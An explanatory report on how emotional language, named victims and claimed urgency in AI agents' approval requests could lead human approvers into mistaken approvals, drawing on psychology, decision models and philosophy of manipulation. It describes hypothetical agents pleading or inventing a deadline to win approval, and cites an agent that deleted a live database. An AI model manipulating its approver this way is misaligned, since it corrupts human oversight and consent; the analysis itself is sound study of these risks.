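# Emotional language, vivid detail and claimed urgency in AI agents' requests for human approval

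## Approval requests and the emotional cues they can carry

An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out by operating other programs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. Such tools read files, run commands, send email or change a database. Before some of these steps, many agents stop and send a person an approval request, a message asking for a yes or a no. The person who answers it is the approver.

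The agent usually writes part of an approval request, so the wording can include more than the approver needs to decide, such as a suffering patient, an alarm or a deadline. Such material might lead to a mistaken approval, in which a person approves an action they would have refused if given a plain statement of the facts and some time to consider them.

### Why agents ask

Much of the research on approval is about software developers, who took up agents quickly. In the 2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey, 31% of developers reported using them, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and describes a typical request, in which the agent stops midway through a task to ask whether it can run a command or change the code, and the developer approves or rejects the action. Reading the finished code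 can't replace this check, because a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

The main safety argument for having agents ask for approval is that they make mistakes, some of them damaging or impossible to undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers cannot test for all of these mistakes before release, because they build agents to work without step-by-step instructions and so cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's steps while it runs.

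The approver also knows things that the agent does not. Whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a project folder depends on how the owner uses the folder, so a fixed list of forbidden commands cannot settle it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) base much of their case for human approval on this point, arguing that a person's intent can only come from that person. They examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while running. They also cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a development task because its configuration let it write to live resources.

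The vendor or the user sets the rules for which actions trigger a request. Under the usual preset for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent edits files and runs commands inside its working folder without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network, and it always asks before using an outside tool labeled "destructive". *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with similar rules. On that platform, an agent always needs approval to write outside the user's project folders, partly because an agent that could edit its own configuration file could loosen its own permissions.

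*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal-assistant system, distinguishes an agent's requests for permission to use a tool from questions it asks because it lacks information. Only the requests for permission count as approval requests here, because only they put an action on hold until someone consents.

During 2026 vendors began handing many approval decisions to software. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or modified files. Since August 2026 an automated check has made most of those decisions by default on several of Anthropic's paid plans. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. OpenAI has built a comparable reviewer for Codex. Trębacz,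 Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Manual approval would have interrupted users for 720 of them. The reviewer refused seven of those 720, and only three ended with the agent stopping to ask a person.

People in such a setup answer far fewer requests, but the remaining ones are likely to be harder, because an automated check has often just refused something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems an organisation runs on). The wording of an agent's request matters most in these cases.

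### What the approver sees

A request can be very short. An example in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation pairs the command "npm test" with the plain-English description "Run test suite". Some coding agents add a one-sentence justification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fuller design, with a plain summary of the action, a coloured signal for how easily someone could undo it, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, and a panel that opens to show why the agent wants to act. The design also makes clear that the agent waits if nobody answers.

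The command in an approval request often helps less than one would expect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) criticises approval prompts for showing commands but not their effects on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several approval screens in an experiment and found that most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant evidence at all.

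An approver who cannot read the command, or cannot tell what it will do, has to rely on the text around it. The language model that writes this text is also working to complete the task. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent optimised to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. An agent that has learned to finish tasks might write persuasive requests without any plan to manipulate, because such requests tend to lead to finished tasks. Whether training has this effect needs separate evidence.

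An approval request does not have to argue for approval. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used permission prompts that described each action and deliberately left out any recommendation to approve it.

### Two uses of one answer

A person's approval permits one action, but it can also be evidence of what they would endorse in general, and designers often use it that way.

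In the simplest case, a "don't ask again" button turns a single answer into a rule. Michael and Roesner describe two research systems, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that treat a user's decision as an update to the permission policy and apply it automatically to later requests. Other systems go further and predict whether a user would grant a permission. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about a range of scenarios, then built a preliminary model that makes this prediction from the context and the person's earlier choices. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers can use people's interactions with a system to train later models, so answers may even shape the agent itself.

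Michael and Roesner object to systems that extend a one-time decision to all future circumstances, because the circumstances may differ. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They add that people may approve a run of requests because they are tired or facing a delivery deadline, so the approvals may reveal little about their preferences. Such errors also accumulate towards broader permissions. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, and that current products have no principled way of narrowing it again.

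Emotional wording can lead someone to approve an action out of pity. As permission, that approval does harm only if the action was a bad one, but as evidence of what the person allows, it misleads even when the action turns out well. If an approver lets an agent skip a safety step out of pity for one child, a system that learns from the answer may record only that this person allows the step to be skipped, and it will apply that lesson when no child is involved.

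### Four cues

Psychologists use "affect" to mean the quick feeling of good or bad that a word, image or idea calls up. People who use the affect heuristic judge risks and benefits by that feeling instead of weighing them separately. A request has emotional loading when its wording or detail stirs more feeling than the facts relevant to the decision require. Four kinds of cue can create this loading.

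| Cue | What it adds to the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional description | Words that call up pity, guilt or distress | "Exhausted parents are crying at the front desk." |
| Identified victim | One specified person who stands to suffer | "Mia, aged six, still has no appointment." |
| Claimed time pressure | A statement or hint that the answer must come quickly | "I need your approval in the next two minutes." |
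| Alarming language | Words of danger or disaster | "CRITICAL: total collapse of the booking system is imminent." |

The cues often appear together, but each can also occur alone, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to another. A request can state a deadline without emotional language ("the maintenance window closes at 18:00") or name a patient without emotional adjectives. Researchers who study charitable giving call the pull of a named person the identifiable-victim effect, the reported tendency to help one specified person more than unspecified or numerous people in equal need. A name and an age also raise vividness, meaning how concrete, personal and easy to picture a description is, regardless of how much information it holds.

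Claimed time pressure also affects how much time the approver has to think. An urgency cue is any wording that states or implies that the approver must answer quickly, whether or not the claim is true. Many urgency cues are true, and some requests do concern a person in danger. An approver who was never told about either would decide badly. Whether a cue makes a request unfair therefore depends on its accuracy and its relevance to the decision.

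### An invented case: the clinic's booking database

The following clinic, its agent and all the figures are invented. A scheduling agent at the clinic finds that online booking has stopped working. Restarting the database should fix it. Staff normally make a backup first, and the agent asks to skip that. In a plain version the request reads:

> May I restart the booking database now, without the usual backup? Online booking is down and a restart should fix it. Skipping the backup carries a 5% chance of losing records that would take staff 400 hours to rebuild. Waiting for the backup would use 10 staff hours.

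A loaded version contains the same figures:

> Six-year-old Mia has had a fever all night, and her frightened mother still can't book her in. Every minute we wait, another sick child goes without help. Please let me restart the booking database now, without the usual backup. Skipping the backup carries a 5% chance of losing records that would take staff 400 hours to rebuild. Waiting for the backup would take up 10 staff hours.

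The example also assumes that staff are taking urgent bookings by telephone, so Mia sees a doctor at the same time whatever the approver decides, and that the 10 hours include every loss the wait causes. Otherwise, Mia's story might be relevant, and the sum would need another term for it.

Skipping the backup would lose, on average, 0.05 × 400 = 20 staff hours, while waiting would lose 10, so the approver should say no. This treats every hour as equally bad; a clinic that especially dreads one large loss has even more reason to refuse. In general, if *p* is the probability of losing the records, *L* is the number of hours needed to rebuild them and *w* is the number of hours lost by waiting, the approver should say yes only if *p* × *L* is smaller than *w*.

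Now suppose the loaded wording makes the wait feel like a loss of 30 hours. The approver compares 20 with 30 and says yes, even though nothing about the database has changed and the approver may have read every figure correctly. Weaker wording could also reverse the answer, as long as it makes the wait feel like a loss of more than 20 hours, twice the true loss. The answer could also reverse if attention to the child makes the danger to the records feel smaller than a 2.5% chance, because the loss from skipping the backup then seems to be less than 10 hours.

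This mistaken approval wastes 10 staff hours on average. The approver will probably never notice, because 95 times in 100 the restart goes smoothly, the clinic saves 10 hours and the decision looks good. If the system also takes the yes as a standing preference and skips the backup at the next ten restarts, the clinic saves 100 hours of waiting but can expect to lose 200 hours to rebuilding. The chance of at least one loss over those ten restarts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

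All of this depends on the 30, which is an assumption. The arithmetic shows that wording *could* reverse a correct answer and how far feelings would have to shift for that to happen, but not that they do shift. A real approver might skip straight to the figures, or find the plea so out of place in a database request that it arouses suspicion. Suspicion can also lead to the wrong answer. If waiting for the backup meant losing 25 hours instead of 10, yes would be the right answer, and an approver put off by Mia's story would wrongly say no. To find out whether wording has this effect on real people, researchers would need to show approvers either the plain request or the loaded one, at random, and count how many in each group say yes.

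## Theories of how feeling changes a yes-or-no judgement

The clinic example assumed that a story about a sick child could make ten lost hours feel like thirty. Psychologists have proposed several ways a feeling might do that. The feeling could shift the approver's estimates of risk and benefit, or override estimates that stay the same. The approver might mistake the feeling for evidence about the action, or stop attending to how likely each outcome is. These theories overlap and often predict the same answer to a request, but they suggest different ways to help an approver resist the wording.

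### The affect heuristic

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) points out that affect can arise without a person's awareness. Reading the word "treasure" is enough to produce it.

The more beneficial a technology seems, the less risky people think it is, even though risk and benefit tend to go together in reality because people seldom tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes an explanation for this mismatch. People associate good or bad feelings with their mental images of a thing, and they draw on those same feelings to judge both its risk and its benefit. Someone who likes nuclear power will therefore tend to call it both useful and safe.

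In an approval request, then, an appealing account of what an action would achieve should also make the action look safer. Mia's story makes the restart seem kind, so the approver should see less danger to the records, even though the story doesn't mention them. The effect depends on what the feeling is about. If the agent writes in alarm about the database itself, touching the database may start to seem frightening, and the approver should then judge the restart both riskier and less useful.

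In one of two experiments by Finucane and colleagues, 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for their risk to Australian society and separately for their benefit. Of these students, 28 had 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit. Hurried people have less time to analyse, so if they rely on a single feeling about each item, their risk and benefit ratings should be more negatively correlated.

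For each item, the researchers correlated the students' ratings of risk and benefit. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Time pressure made the correlation more negative for 19 of the 23 items, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Correlations within each student's own ratings showed a weaker effect (−0.45 against −0.33), of borderline significance. The time pressure was also mild. Students under pressure spent 101 seconds on the 23 risk ratings and the others spent 127, about a second more per item, so the experiment compared quick judgements with slightly slower ones.

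The other experiment varied information instead of time. Students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives both 213 and 219 as their number) rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each and rated them again. One group's passages all described high risk, and the other groups' described low risk, high benefit or low benefit. No passage covered both risk and benefit. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. If they had judged risk and benefit separately, the passage should not have changed the benefit rating.

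Ten of the twelve combinations of passage and technology followed this pattern. Individual students followed it much less consistently. The rating that the passage addressed moved in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022) repeated the information experiment with the original materials, a preregistered plan and 1,552 participants, half American and half British. The main finding held in both countries. Passages about high benefit lowered risk ratings by about 0.6 points out of ten, but passages about low benefit did not raise them. The high-benefit passages are the nearest match to an agent that dwells on what its action would achieve.

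This is good evidence that praising a thing can make it look safer, but not that feeling is the reason. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither team showed that one rating influenced the other through affect, and that some participants may simply have read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The passages also differ from a well-made approval request, which covers both risk and benefit and so leaves the reader less to infer from feeling. The British half of the replication included a group that read about both, but the researchers dropped it from the analysis because it could not test the relationship they were studying. They also did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, so the claim that hurry strengthens the effect needs support from other research on rushed decisions.

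### Risk as feelings

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that people estimate a risk, mostly from how likely and how severe the harm is, and react to it emotionally at the same time. The emotional reaction depends on things that barely affect the estimate, such as how easily the person can picture the harm and how soon it might come. When the two responses conflict, the emotion often decides what the person does. The theory concerns emotions felt at the moment of choice, such as dread, rather than the regret someone expects to feel afterwards.

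An experiment could distinguish this theory from the affect heuristic by asking approvers in the clinic example to write down their own estimates of the chance of losing the records and the harm from waiting before they answer. If the affect heuristic is right, people who read about Mia will tend to write down a lower chance of loss. If risk as feelings is right, they may write down the correct figures, agree that waiting is less harmful and still approve the restart. Repeating the figures might help approvers whose estimates have drifted, but it would do little for those whose estimates are already correct.

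Writers do not always distinguish "risk as feelings" from the "affect heuristic". In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, for example, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) use "risk as feelings" for people's fast, intuitive reactions to danger and call reliance on those reactions the affect heuristic.

Loewenstein and colleagues' evidence on vividness includes a study of flight insurance. People offered to pay more for a policy covering death from "terrorist acts" than for one covering death from all possible causes, although the broader policy includes terrorism. Naming a child in a request might work in the same way, and vividness may partly explain the identifiable-victim effect.

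In an experiment on nearness in time, students could earn a dollar by telling a joke to their class the following week. Nine volunteered and 49 declined. When the moment came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. If fear grows like this as an action approaches, a person who sets a permission policy in advance may answer differently when a prompt appears seconds before the command runs.

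Fear of the action would normally push the approver towards no. Loaded wording could instead push them towards yes by making delay the frightening option, as "every minute we wait" does in the clinic request. It could also fail if the approver finds the message distressing and dismisses it without reading the details. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment at a state fair in which people reacted in a similar way: visitors who saw the most frightening film about smoking and lung cancer were less willing to have a chest X-ray.

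In one study cited in their review, anxious people preferred safer options for themselves, but anxiety made no such difference when they chose for a hypothetical other person. Approvers often decide on behalf of an employer, a client or a patient, so studies of personal risk may overstate how much an approver's own fear affects the decision.

### Affect as information

According to the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and they can mistake a feeling that has another source for a reaction to the thing they are judging. In one of their studies, people rated their lives as less satisfying in rainy weather than in sunny weather, but the difference disappeared when they had reason to blame their low mood on the rain.

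Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that a feeling generally loses some or all of its influence once a person traces it to a source irrelevant to the decision, though they also cite a later study with contrary results. If this principle applies to approval requests, a short notice ("the patient's story does not affect this decision") would weaken the effect of Mia's fever on the approver. Risk as feelings gives less reason to expect that, since people with phobias often remain afraid even when they know there is little to fear.

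The theory also predicts that feelings can carry over from one request to the next. An approver who has just read a distressing request might judge the next one differently, even if it is plain. An experiment that shows the same person loaded and plain requests in turn could therefore underestimate or distort the difference in their effects.

It is uncertain how much feelings unrelated to a decision change people's willingness to take risks. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki and co-authors used a positive or negative experience to influence mood and found no systematic effect on risk-taking. Their results also cast doubt on fear as the mechanism. However, participants took more risk the better they felt, which fits the affect-as-information theory. If the same holds for approvers, a message that makes them miserable could make them less willing to approve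 a risky action.

### Neglect of probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that this tendency is greatest when emotions are intense. He adds that large differences in probability still affect people's choices, though less than they should, and that people consider probability more when they can see the harm of ignoring it.

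Much of the experimental case comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They reasoned that people respond less to changes in probability when an outcome stirs strong feeling. In one of their experiments, as Loewenstein and colleagues report it, participants stated the most they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome:

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
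|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of the shock rose 99-fold, but the price rose by less than half. Older laboratory studies had found a similar pattern in physical arousal. People waiting for a possible shock became more aroused if they expected a stronger one, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero.

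Another of their experiments did not replicate. Forty participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When either prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When either prize had only a 1% chance, 70% did, as one would expect if the thought of the kiss mattered more than the odds. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the choice with 7,218 people. They found that 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. The entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* by the open-science organisation FORRT lists no other replication of the paper.

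The failed replication removes a good part of the support for the general theory. It does not refute the shock result, which concerned something unpleasant and used prices instead of a choice, but that result now needs a large replication too.

A later study by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser came closer to comparing plain and loaded wording. Reason's *Fear Factor* reports that students said they would pay four times more to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after an emotional story about the horrors of cancer. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also found that people would pay the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water even when the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment for a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as for a certain one, which agrees with Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock result.

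If people do neglect probability, an agent gets most of the persuasive effect just by mentioning possible harm to a patient, whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Researchers could test this by varying the stated chance. The share of requests approved should follow that chance closely when the wording is plain and change much less when it is emotional. Describing the opposite danger just as vividly would be a poor remedy, because the approver would then have two frightening outcomes in mind and little sense of how likely either is. Sunstein's point about visible drawbacks suggests stating the drawbacks of approving right beside the plea.

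### A model of the approver's threshold

All four theories describe how a person reaches a yes-or-no decision. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives a simple method of counting the errors. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Call a request worthy if the approver would allow it given the plain facts and time to think, and unworthy otherwise. Each request leaves the approver with an overall impression of its merit, and the approver says yes when that impression is above a threshold *c*. Impressions vary from one request to the next. For worthy requests they follow a normal distribution centred at +0.75, and for unworthy ones a normal distribution centred at −0.75, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

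P(yes | worthy) = Φ(0.75 − *c*)

P(yes | unworthy) = Φ(−0.75 − *c*)

With the threshold at 0, the approver allows 77% of worthy requests and 23% of unworthy ones. If emotional wording lowers the threshold to −0.5, those figures rise to 89% and 40%. Approvers who become more willing to say yes make more mistaken approvals and fewer mistaken refusals.

Whether lowering the threshold does more harm than good depends on how common unworthy requests are and how much harm they do. If 900 of 1,000 requests are worthy, lowering the threshold adds about 109 correct approvals and about 17 mistaken ones, so the approver loses overall only if a mistaken approval does more than about six times the harm of a mistaken refusal. A mistaken approval is unlikely to be that harmful when the request is for a delayed formatting change, but it easily could be when the request is to delete a live database.

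The wording might instead leave the threshold alone and raise the approver's impression of each loaded request by 0.5. If every request is loaded, the approval rates come out exactly the same, so yes-or-no answers alone cannot show which of the two happened. The results change when only some requests are loaded:

| Which requests are loaded | Worthy requests approved | Unworthy requests approved |
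|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 23% |
| All | 89% | 40% |
| Only unworthy ones | 77% | 40% |
| Only worthy ones | 89% | 23% |

When an agent pleads in every request, the approver can learn to discount the pleading. Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores the original 77% and 23%.

Pleading that occurs only in unworthy requests does more damage, because it reduces the distance between the centres of the two distributions from 1.5 to 1, making worthy and unworthy requests harder to tell apart. An approver who raises the threshold to 0.5 brings mistaken approvals back down to 23%, but then allows only 60% of worthy requests. An agent could fall into this pattern without intending to deceive, because a weak case needs more persuasion.

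An approver who knows that pleas are more common in unworthy requests can decide better by treating a plea as a warning. If pleas appear in 60% of unworthy requests and 20% of worthy ones, a plea triples the odds that the request is unworthy. Pleas help the approver if they appear mostly in worthy requests, as they might if the agent reserved them for real emergencies. A rise in the overall approval rate could therefore mean better decisions or worse ones. To tell which, an experiment on emotional wording needs good and bad requests in realistic proportions and a record of which ones agents word emotionally.

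### A model of what a learner infers

A different error arises when a system treats answers as evidence of what the approver wants, as a "don't ask again" button or a model that predicts permissions does. Let *u* be the person's considered inclination towards an action, positive if they lean towards allowing it and negative if they lean against. Let *b* be the push from the wording. A simple model of the answer is:

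P(yes) = σ(*u* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that *u* = −0.4. With plain wording, *b* is 0 and the person approves 40% of the time. Loaded wording with *b* = 1 raises the sum to 0.6 and the approval rate to 65%.

A learner that uses only the answers and ignores *b* will attribute the whole 0.6 to the person's inclination, and so classify someone who leans against the action as endorsing it. If it then approves the action automatically in 100 later cases, it will allow about 60 that the person would have refused under plain wording.

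Collecting more answers to loaded requests would increase the learner's confidence in the wrong value without correcting it, because the approval rate depends only on the sum of *u* and *b*. An inclination (*u*) of 0.6 with no push (*b*) produces the same approval rate as an inclination of −0.4 with a push of 1.

The push can also be negative if the approver finds the pleading suspicious. A person with *u* = 0.4 would approve a plain request 60% of the time. With *b* = −1, the rate falls to 35%, and the learner records an objection to an action the person is inclined to allow.

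To separate *u* from *b*, the learner needs answers to plain and loaded requests for the same action under otherwise similar conditions. If the plain wording has no push of its own, the plain answers give *u* directly, and the difference in log-odds between the two sets gives *b*. In the example, approval rates of 40% and 65% correspond to log-odds of about −0.4 and 0.6, so *b* is about 1. *b* might vary between approvers and actions, so a learner that corrects for the average push could still misread the people whom emotional wording affects most.

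## When an emotional appeal is a fair part of a request

Emotion should sometimes influence an approver's decision, so a learner that subtracts all the influence of emotional wording will sometimes remove an appropriate response. If fire is spreading towards the server room, an approver who feels no alarm has misunderstood the situation, and an agent that calls the fire "a change in local conditions" has written a bad request. A good account of manipulation would count an irrelevant story about a sick child as manipulative, but not an honest alarm about the fire. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, which differ much more about true emotional appeals than about lies.

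### Three requests with a deadline

To compare the accounts, suppose the clinic has a real deadline. Booking for tomorrow's appointments opens at 18:00, before the backup can finish. If online booking is still down then, staff must take the bookings by telephone, and this extra work is the 10 hours lost by waiting. Skipping the backup still loses 20 hours on average, so the approver should still refuse. Mia still sees a doctor at the same time either way. Every version of the request fully describes the risk to the records.

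The calm request states the deadline and its cost:

> Tomorrow's appointments open at 18:00. If online booking is still down, staff will spend 10 hours taking bookings by telephone.

The Mia request adds one true sentence:

> Six-year-old Mia has had a fever all night, and her frightened mother is trying to book her in.

The false-deadline request reads exactly like the calm one, but the agent knows that appointments don't open until the next morning, after the backup finishes, so waiting would do no harm.

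### Bypassing or weakening reason

People often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, the description fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but none of the three requests, because the approver reads and thinks about each one.

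Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. The false deadline fits this definition because the approver does not know it is false. Mia's story is not hidden. A standard objection to the definition is that most guilt trips are not hidden either, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Its defenders could answer that the approver sees the story but does not notice that it has made the records seem safer, as the affect heuristic predicts.

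A definition of manipulation that counts every non-rational influence is too broad. Graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the smoker nothing new. Asking someone to imagine an action being done to them is an ordinary moral argument.

Other philosophers hold that manipulation works through a person's reasoning and makes it worse. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. One way to apply this is to ask whether the agent would have written the same sentence if the facts were different. An honest agent would drop the 18:00 deadline if appointments opened the next morning. But it could mention Mia's fever whether the chance of losing the records was 0.05% or 50%, and whether or not the restart would help her.

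### Faulty mental states

The philosopher Robert Noggle gave a more exact account of what goes wrong in manipulation in 1996. In his view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short when a person dwells on something less relevant to the choice.

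The false deadline creates a false belief. Mia's story contains no false statement, but it draws attention to a child the decision does not affect and makes readers afraid for her. It probably also creates a false belief, because most readers will assume she has to wait for the restart. The agent could correct that by adding "staff will book her in by telephone", but then it would have little reason to mention her.

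Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" extends the idea to pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. On this account, pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. Risk as feelings predicts this kind of mistake, while the affect heuristic predicts a faulty belief about the risk. The encyclopedia leaves open whether philosophers will accept that pressure always works this way.

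Intention is a harder problem for approval requests. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as "influencer-centered" because it defines manipulation by what the influencer intends. An agent that learned to write pleas because pleas led to approvals may have no view on whether the approver's fear is appropriate. Michael Klenk's account suits such an agent better, because it describes manipulators as negligent, meaning that they use a method of influence without regard to whether it shows the other person real reasons. Another option is to judge the approver's fear by whether it fits the facts, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

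### The chance to reflect

Sunstein asks whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity for reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree. The false deadline does badly on this test because it misinforms the approver and takes away time they could have used to check. The Mia request might pass if it arrives at noon, with all the figures and six hours to consider them, but it would be much harder to defend if it arrived at 17:58.

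The calm request may also fail the test if the agent knew about the problem at noon and waited until 17:58 to ask. Every word would still be true and unemotional, but the agent would have left the approver no time to reflect, which the wording alone would not show.

Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation. In a 2025 book he proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, and argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

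| Account | Calm request | Mia request | False deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Fair | Fair, unless the approver cannot easily notice its effect | Manipulative |
| Failure to track reasons | Fair | Manipulative if deliberate | Manipulative |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Fair | Manipulative if the agent is trying to cause misplaced fear or attention | Manipulative |
| Reflective choice (Sunstein) | Fair if it leaves time to think | Depends on the time and information given | Manipulative |

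Under most of these accounts, the false deadline would count as a mistake if the agent had merely misread the clinic's calendar. The approver would be no better off, so checking whether deadlines are true is useful whichever account is right.

### What feeling can tell an approver

Now suppose the clinic's telephones are down too, so that Mia's appointment and those of 39 other patients depend on the restart. Her story is then relevant, and there is a serious argument for including it.

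The argument comes from Slovic's work on what he calls psychic numbing. People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people in danger, and it can even shrink as that number rises. Slovic holds that figures that arouse no feeling mean little to readers and so don't move them to act. An approver who reads only that "40 patients will wait another day" may therefore underestimate the harm. On this view, fear for a feverish child is partly a correct perception of what the delay involves, and removing it makes the decision worse.

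Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. The opposite extreme is to hold back helpful advice or fail to stop someone from doing something very dangerous. An agent that describes an emergency too blandly errs in that direction.

However, Mia's story would read the same if four patients were waiting or 400, so the approver can learn from it what kind of harm is at stake but not how much. It also describes only one side. If the database loses its records, other sick people may lose appointments they have already booked, and they don't appear in the request. Slovic thinks feelings respond too poorly to large numbers to be trusted alone, so he looks to laws and institutions that make people reason deliberately about mass suffering. That suggests an approval request should describe the harm on both sides concretely and give the number of people affected on each. A fixed format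 that allowed only figures would keep out irrelevant stories, but it could also hide what the figures mean.

Even if no wording is neutral, an agent is not entitled to choose whatever wording gets its request approved. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation in terms of either 90% survival or 10% mortality, or at least put one of them first. The encyclopedia compares this kind of unavoidable influence to a crowded subway car, where passengers inevitably bump into each other but are not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

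Many philosophers accept that serious consequences can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. An agent might apply the same reasoning when lives are at stake, but approval requests are rarely so clear-cut, and the agent can usually just describe a real emergency. The approver is also there to catch the agent's mistakes, including mistakes about what counts as an emergency. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent. By the same reasoning, a manipulated approval gives the agent weaker permission to act, even if the action turns out well.

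### What developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, allows Claude to appeal to emotions only "in ways that are accurate and relevant". The false deadline breaks this rule because it is inaccurate. The original Mia request is accurate but irrelevant, because the decision makes no difference to her. Anthropic's rule against deception also covers that request, since it includes deception through technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implications.

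A true but overly emotional request is harder to classify when the telephones are down and Mia's story is relevant. The rule covers it only if "accurate" means that the feeling should be in proportion to the facts, not just that the facts should be true. Anthropic also forbids persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and naming one child out of 40 to get approval could be such a technique.

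The constitution allows Claude some choice of emphasis in order to be kind. In one example, a person asks whether they could have prevented their pet's death from an illness that nobody caught in time. Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that grief reflects how much the person cared. An approval request differs from this example because its emphasis affects a decision that is still open, rather than comforting someone about the past.

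In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two that apply here. Honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A false deadline violates honesty and transparency. A plea that is true but overwrought could still conflict with facilitating human agency, though that value is broad and leaves much to interpretation.

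Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not make a false emotional appeal by inventing a death in the family. It must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee. The example settles whether the model may tell such a lie to an outside company, which is an easier question than whether it may tell the approver a true emotional story.

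The Spec also has "red-line principles", which thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found unchanged from the previous version. In that version, OpenAI (2025) promises not to let its models "be used for" targeted or scaled manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This wording better fits people who use a model to manipulate others than an agent pleading with its own user.

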